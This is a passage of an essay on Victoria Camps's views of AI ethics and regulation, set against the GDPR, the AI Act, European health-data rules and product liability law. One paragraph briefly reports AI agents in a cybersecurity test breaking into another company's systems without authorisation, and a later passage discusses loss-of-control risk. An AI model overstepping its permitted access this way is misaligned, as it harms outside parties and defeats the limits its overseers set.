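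Camps nevertheless asked most plainly for law in this interview. She called AI progress and mentioned fast calculation and medical diagnosis, but she thought it partly limits freedom by imposing a way of doing things. When people look for something online, she said, websites steer them to search in a particular way, and this affects how they learn. She therefore called for regulation by governments and supranational bodies, alongside users' own restraint. She did not say what the rules should contain. For Europeans this was a modest demand, because the AI Act had been in force for more than a year.

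Later in the interview, she said that having an ethical code solves nothing, because the hard part is practising it. She was talking about values such as equality, not about AI companies, but the remark applies reasonably well to those companies' codes.

She was less clear about speech. When Delgado asked how to separate free expression from hatred on social networks, Camps replied that people should above all regulate themselves, since one has to know the context of an insult. She complained that people accept only legal limits; if no law forbids swearing in parliament, members do as they please. Then she called for more limits "from outside" and for an end to the celebration of public insults. Those limits could equally be criminal laws, a parliament's rules of order or a platform's conditions of use. A criminal law would have to take account of the context of an insult, which she had said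 one has to know.

This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind. In the 1990s Camps already wanted a public council to supervise broadcasters' self-regulation, and in 2020 she wanted strict control over the state's use of health data. Even her demand for outside limits on speech has a precedent in her earlier argument that the media cannot judge their own conduct impartially. The questions also differed. The moderator in 2021 asked about neutrality and conscience, while Delgado asked directly how AI should be regulated.

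The best evidence that Camps really changed her position is her 2021 remark about obsolescence. If she meant statutes, then by 2025 she had either stopped believing that they become outdated too quickly or decided that an outdated law is better than none, and she has not explained which.

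## What does she say about European rules on data and AI?

Camps has said more about personal data than about AI law, and much of it is critical. In spring 2020, during the pandemic, she told Fundación Pablo VI that the right to privacy had practically disappeared. She said it was easy to track people's movements and that people were already selling their data to many platforms. According to the foundation, she said at the closing debate of its seminar in June 2021 that people want to keep their right to privacy, but that this is very hard in a world "dominated by the data business". José Manuel González-Páramo, a former BBVA executive who also spoke, added that people give up private data without realising it and that this can ruin lives.

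Camps describes how Google uses personal data in her foreword to *En què pensen els robots?* ("What Do Robots Think About?"), a book by Júlia Martín Badia and Pau Valls Murtra in which two invented schoolteachers discuss the ethics of technology. She writes that every Google search supplies personal data that the company uses to offer people more things and create more needs. She calls free information a fiction because people give data in exchange for it, and those data serve interests hidden from them. Pagès Editors' *Guia de lectura. En què pensen els robots?* dates the Catalan edition to March 2022, and Editorial Milenio publishes a Spanish one.

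By October 2024 she was more favourable, telling UOC that data protection policy was "very advanced", though it contained contradictions. This is compatible with her bleak remark of 2020, because a right that is strong in law can still be weak in practice. For example, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram made people accept personalised advertising in order to use them. The Irish regulator fined their owner, Meta, €390 million for this in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

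### The streaming profile under the GDPR

Camps illustrated the contradiction with television. She said that companies that ask for her personal data request her consent and promise to protect it. But a platform that records which series she likes, she said, uses algorithms to profile her and suggest others, in its own interest and without asking her permission.

The GDPR covers this. A bare record of what Camps has watched is personal data, and using it to predict that she will enjoy a Danish crime drama is profiling. The company has to tell her that it does this, for what purpose and on what legal ground.

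But it does not always need her permission, because consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. A streaming company would most likely rely on its contract with the subscriber or on its legitimate interests.

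In a July 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to what the customer signed up for. It doubted that personalised content met this test on a social network, because the network could offer an equivalent service without it. A streaming company would also have some difficulty showing that it needs to profile subscribers, since they could find films in an alphabetical catalogue.

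Legitimate interests are a better fit. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the subscriber's interests and rights do not outweigh it. That check depends partly on what she can reasonably expect. Most subscribers expect a service to remember what they have watched, but few would expect it to sell an estimate of their political views. Camps objected that the platform uses the subscriber's data in its own interest, but the law allows this within these limits.

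What she can do depends on the company's legal ground for profiling her. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object for reasons connected with her own situation. For example, she might share a television and not want the home screen to reveal an illness she has been watching documentaries about. The company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override hers. She needs no reason to stop profiling for direct marketing, such as emails advertising new series. If the company relies on the contract, she has no right to object, though she can dispute that the profile is necessary.

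Camps's complaint is strongest when a profile reveals something sensitive. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and in 2022 the Court of Justice extended that protection to data that reveal such things indirectly. A company would normally need a viewer's explicit consent to infer her sexual orientation from the series she watches.

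Users do face the contradiction she noticed, but much of it comes from having two sets of rules. An older directive on electronic communications generally requires websites to ask before they store or read non-essential information, such as advertising cookies, on someone's device. People therefore get consent requests all day, some of them about trivial things, while a company can build a detailed profile of them from its own records without asking.

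More requests for consent would not necessarily help. At the 2021 debate the theologian Julio Martínez said that informed consent was poorly developed and that people lose track of what they have accepted. A service that left profiling off until Camps switched it on would protect her better. The GDPR requires companies to protect data by default, but regulators have not generally read this as a ban on personalised recommendations. The Digital Services Act's right to recommendations without profiling does not help her much either, because it applies to very large platforms and search engines. A service that shows only films it has licensed does not usually count as a platform under the Act.

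Legitimate interests, the legal ground that probably permits her streaming profile, may become more important. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating explicitly in the GDPR that companies can rely on this ground to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards that include an unconditional right to object.

### Health data

Camps was more optimistic about medicine. She told UOC that rules can protect the confidentiality of health data more effectively than any other aspect of AI, and gave the example of encrypting personal data so that hospitals can digitise medical records. Encryption protects records from outsiders, but it does not restrict the people who hold the key. Those people had worried her in 2020, when she wanted strict control over the state's use of health data.

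The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, research and protection against serious cross-border threats to health. A ministry tracking an epidemic can therefore act without every patient's consent, but it needs a law that sets safeguards and may not collect more data than the purpose requires.

Enforcement against the state is weaker than Camps wanted, at least in Spain. Under Spanish law, the data protection agency cannot fine most public bodies. In 2022, the agency found that the government had broken the GDPR with its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, but could only reprimand the departments responsible.

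A later EU law addresses discrimination more directly. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will let researchers, companies and authorities apply to reuse health records, including to train algorithms. They will work in secure computing environments and cannot use the records to set someone's insurance premium, decide on a job offer or target advertising. Patients will be able to opt out. Most of the rules on reuse apply only from March 2029. Camps does not seem to have commented on these rules, but they closely match her position in 2020 because they allow others to use the data and mainly restrict what they may do with it.

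### The declaration she named

When UOC asked about existing regulations, Camps said that all regulation needs an ethical basis. She said the most significant text so far was perhaps the 2022 European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which she described as a framework to guide more specific rules in the member states. She referred readers to Martín and Valls's book for a fuller list.

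The presidents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed the declaration in December 2022. It is political, so nobody can sue a company for breaching it. Its chapters cover putting people at the centre, inclusion, freedom of choice, participation in public life, safety and sustainability. The signatories commit to AI that serves as a tool for people and increases human well-being. They also say that data protection includes people's control over how their data is used and who it is shared with.

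Camps's other remarks suggest why this appealed to her. In the same interview, she said that medical AI should always serve people's well-being, and her complaint about the streaming profile was about losing control. She also has a good precedent for taking declarations seriously in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which she told Delgado had been made possible by the recovery after the last century's two world wars. It was not a treaty either, but it led to binding ones.

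The digital declaration has had less chance to play this role because much of the binding law came before it. When the presidents signed it, the GDPR had applied for four years, the Digital Services Act was already in force, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The declaration mostly gathers principles from existing law and policy, so it is a useful summary but hardly the most significant text. For example, a viewer who wants a streaming company to delete her profile has to rely on the GDPR rather than the declaration.

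Camps did not name the AI Act in the interview UOC published in 2024, two months after the Act came into force, and she does not appear to have named it anywhere else. The omission in the interview is understandable, since the subject was health and none of the Act's bans or duties yet applied. Her closest comment is her 2025 call for regulation by governments and supranational bodies, so it is not known whether she thinks the Act is too strict, too weak or about right.

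### What the AI Act requires

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices outright, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, scoring citizens on their social behaviour so as to treat them unfairly, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases.

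High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties. They include AI that selects job applicants, marks exams, assesses credit or helps to decide asylum claims, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. All of them are subject to the same duties on risk, data and human oversight as emergency triage software. Providers must also keep records, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses cannot be exempted from these duties as a minor tool if it profiles people. The list does not include recommending television series, so the Act leaves Camps's example almost entirely to data protection law.

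Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. All of them must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material they trained on. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, though the Act relaxes this for some open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

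In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates in May 2026, and on a ban on AI that creates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
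| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Apply; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

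On this timetable, the part of the Act that best matches Camps's concerns will take effect last. Asked in 2024 which uses of AI troubled her most, she named those that could affect privacy, breach a fundamental right such as non-discrimination, or lead to unfairness, and then misinformation. The rules on deepfakes, which cover some misinformation, have begun to apply. The main safeguards against discriminatory hiring systems do not yet bind the providers of those systems, although ordinary equality law and the GDPR do apply to employers who use them.

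Camps also wanted someone to monitor and remedy "dangerous or useless" applications. The AI Act addresses danger, but it does not generally require a provider to show that a high-risk system does any good. A useless hiring tool could comply as long as its provider described its accuracy honestly and controlled its risks. Medical device law is stricter and requires manufacturers to present clinical evidence of benefit.

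### Does AI do only what people program it to do?

These views rest on Camps's understanding of AI, which she told UOC had so far only done what people program it to do. She thought that, without awareness or feelings, it could not be very creative or cope with unforeseen emotion. The foreword says more bluntly that algorithms do not think and will never be conscious.

Taken literally, the claim about programming was already wrong in 2024. A language model's developers write a training procedure and choose the data. The procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting text, and further training rewards the kinds of answers the developers want. Nobody writes the rule that produces a particular answer, and developers have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

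The AI Act depends on this difference. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If AI only carried out its programmers' instructions, the Act would cover very little.

The inference from feelings to creativity does not hold either. Whether a machine can produce something new and valuable is separate from whether it is conscious, and by 2026 AI models had found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. AI also does not reliably keep to what people ask of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August.

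Camps's claim is easier to defend if it is about responsibility. People choose the training data, set the goals and decide which tools and networks a system can reach, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it never programmed the harmful act. Camps makes a similar point at the end of the foreword, where she writes that human beings must answer for what machines do.

### Uses and models

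Camps also told UOC that the danger of AI, as of all innovations, is using it without limits. In January 2020, she had already told Eduardo Madina, in an interview for the magazine *Ethic*, that every technological innovation is positive and that people could direct it towards human well-being, though with caution. Piedra Alegría (2023) quotes the remark in *Anotaciones iniciales para una reflexión ética sobre la regulación de la Inteligencia*. The foreword likewise says that technology itself should never be despised and that the harm can come from how people use it.

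This is hard to reconcile with her 2021 statement that nothing human beings have made is neutral. Pagès Editors also takes the opposite view in its guide to the book she introduced, arguing that technology is more than an instrument people can use well or badly, because it creates new ways of working and cooperating. Camps partly accepts this in the foreword, where she asks what algorithms do with us as well as what we do with them.

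The bans and the high-risk duties fit her focus on use, because they depend on what a system is used for. For example, image-analysis software that is harmless for sorting holiday photographs may be illegal when an employer uses it to judge whether staff are sad.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have no single use. The same model can help one person study chemistry and help another make a poison, and its provider cannot foresee every request. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, it is dangerous before any customer has chosen a purpose for it, and a thief who copies it gets the same ability. Limits on use would come too late in such cases, so the Act requires the provider to test and secure the model itself.

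One could defend Camps by counting the testing of a powerful agent as a "use", so that a company that tests one without proper isolation has failed to set limits. But if "use" is that broad, it covers almost everything a developer does, and the principle no longer helps a legislator decide whether to put a duty on the developer, the employer or the end user.

In her foreword, Camps also warns against apocalyptic thinking. She treats a robot rebellion as science fiction that distracts people from present problems, and predicts that, with prudence, people will not let technology eliminate them. In 2022 this was a reasonable plea to attend to the problems she mentions, including fake news, hostile social networks and the trade in personal data. It is less persuasive now that developers have to plan for systems that evade their control. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose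 models to help show that they comply with the Act. The code includes loss of control among the risks that providers of the most capable models must assess. Assessing this risk does not require believing that the models are conscious or want to rebel.

European law is so far consistent with Camps's view that people must answer for machines. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Piedra Alegría objects that this could have let the companies behind a robot escape liability. The Commission did not take up the idea. A revised directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make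 other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient injured by faulty software will therefore have a clearer route to compensation than a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm.
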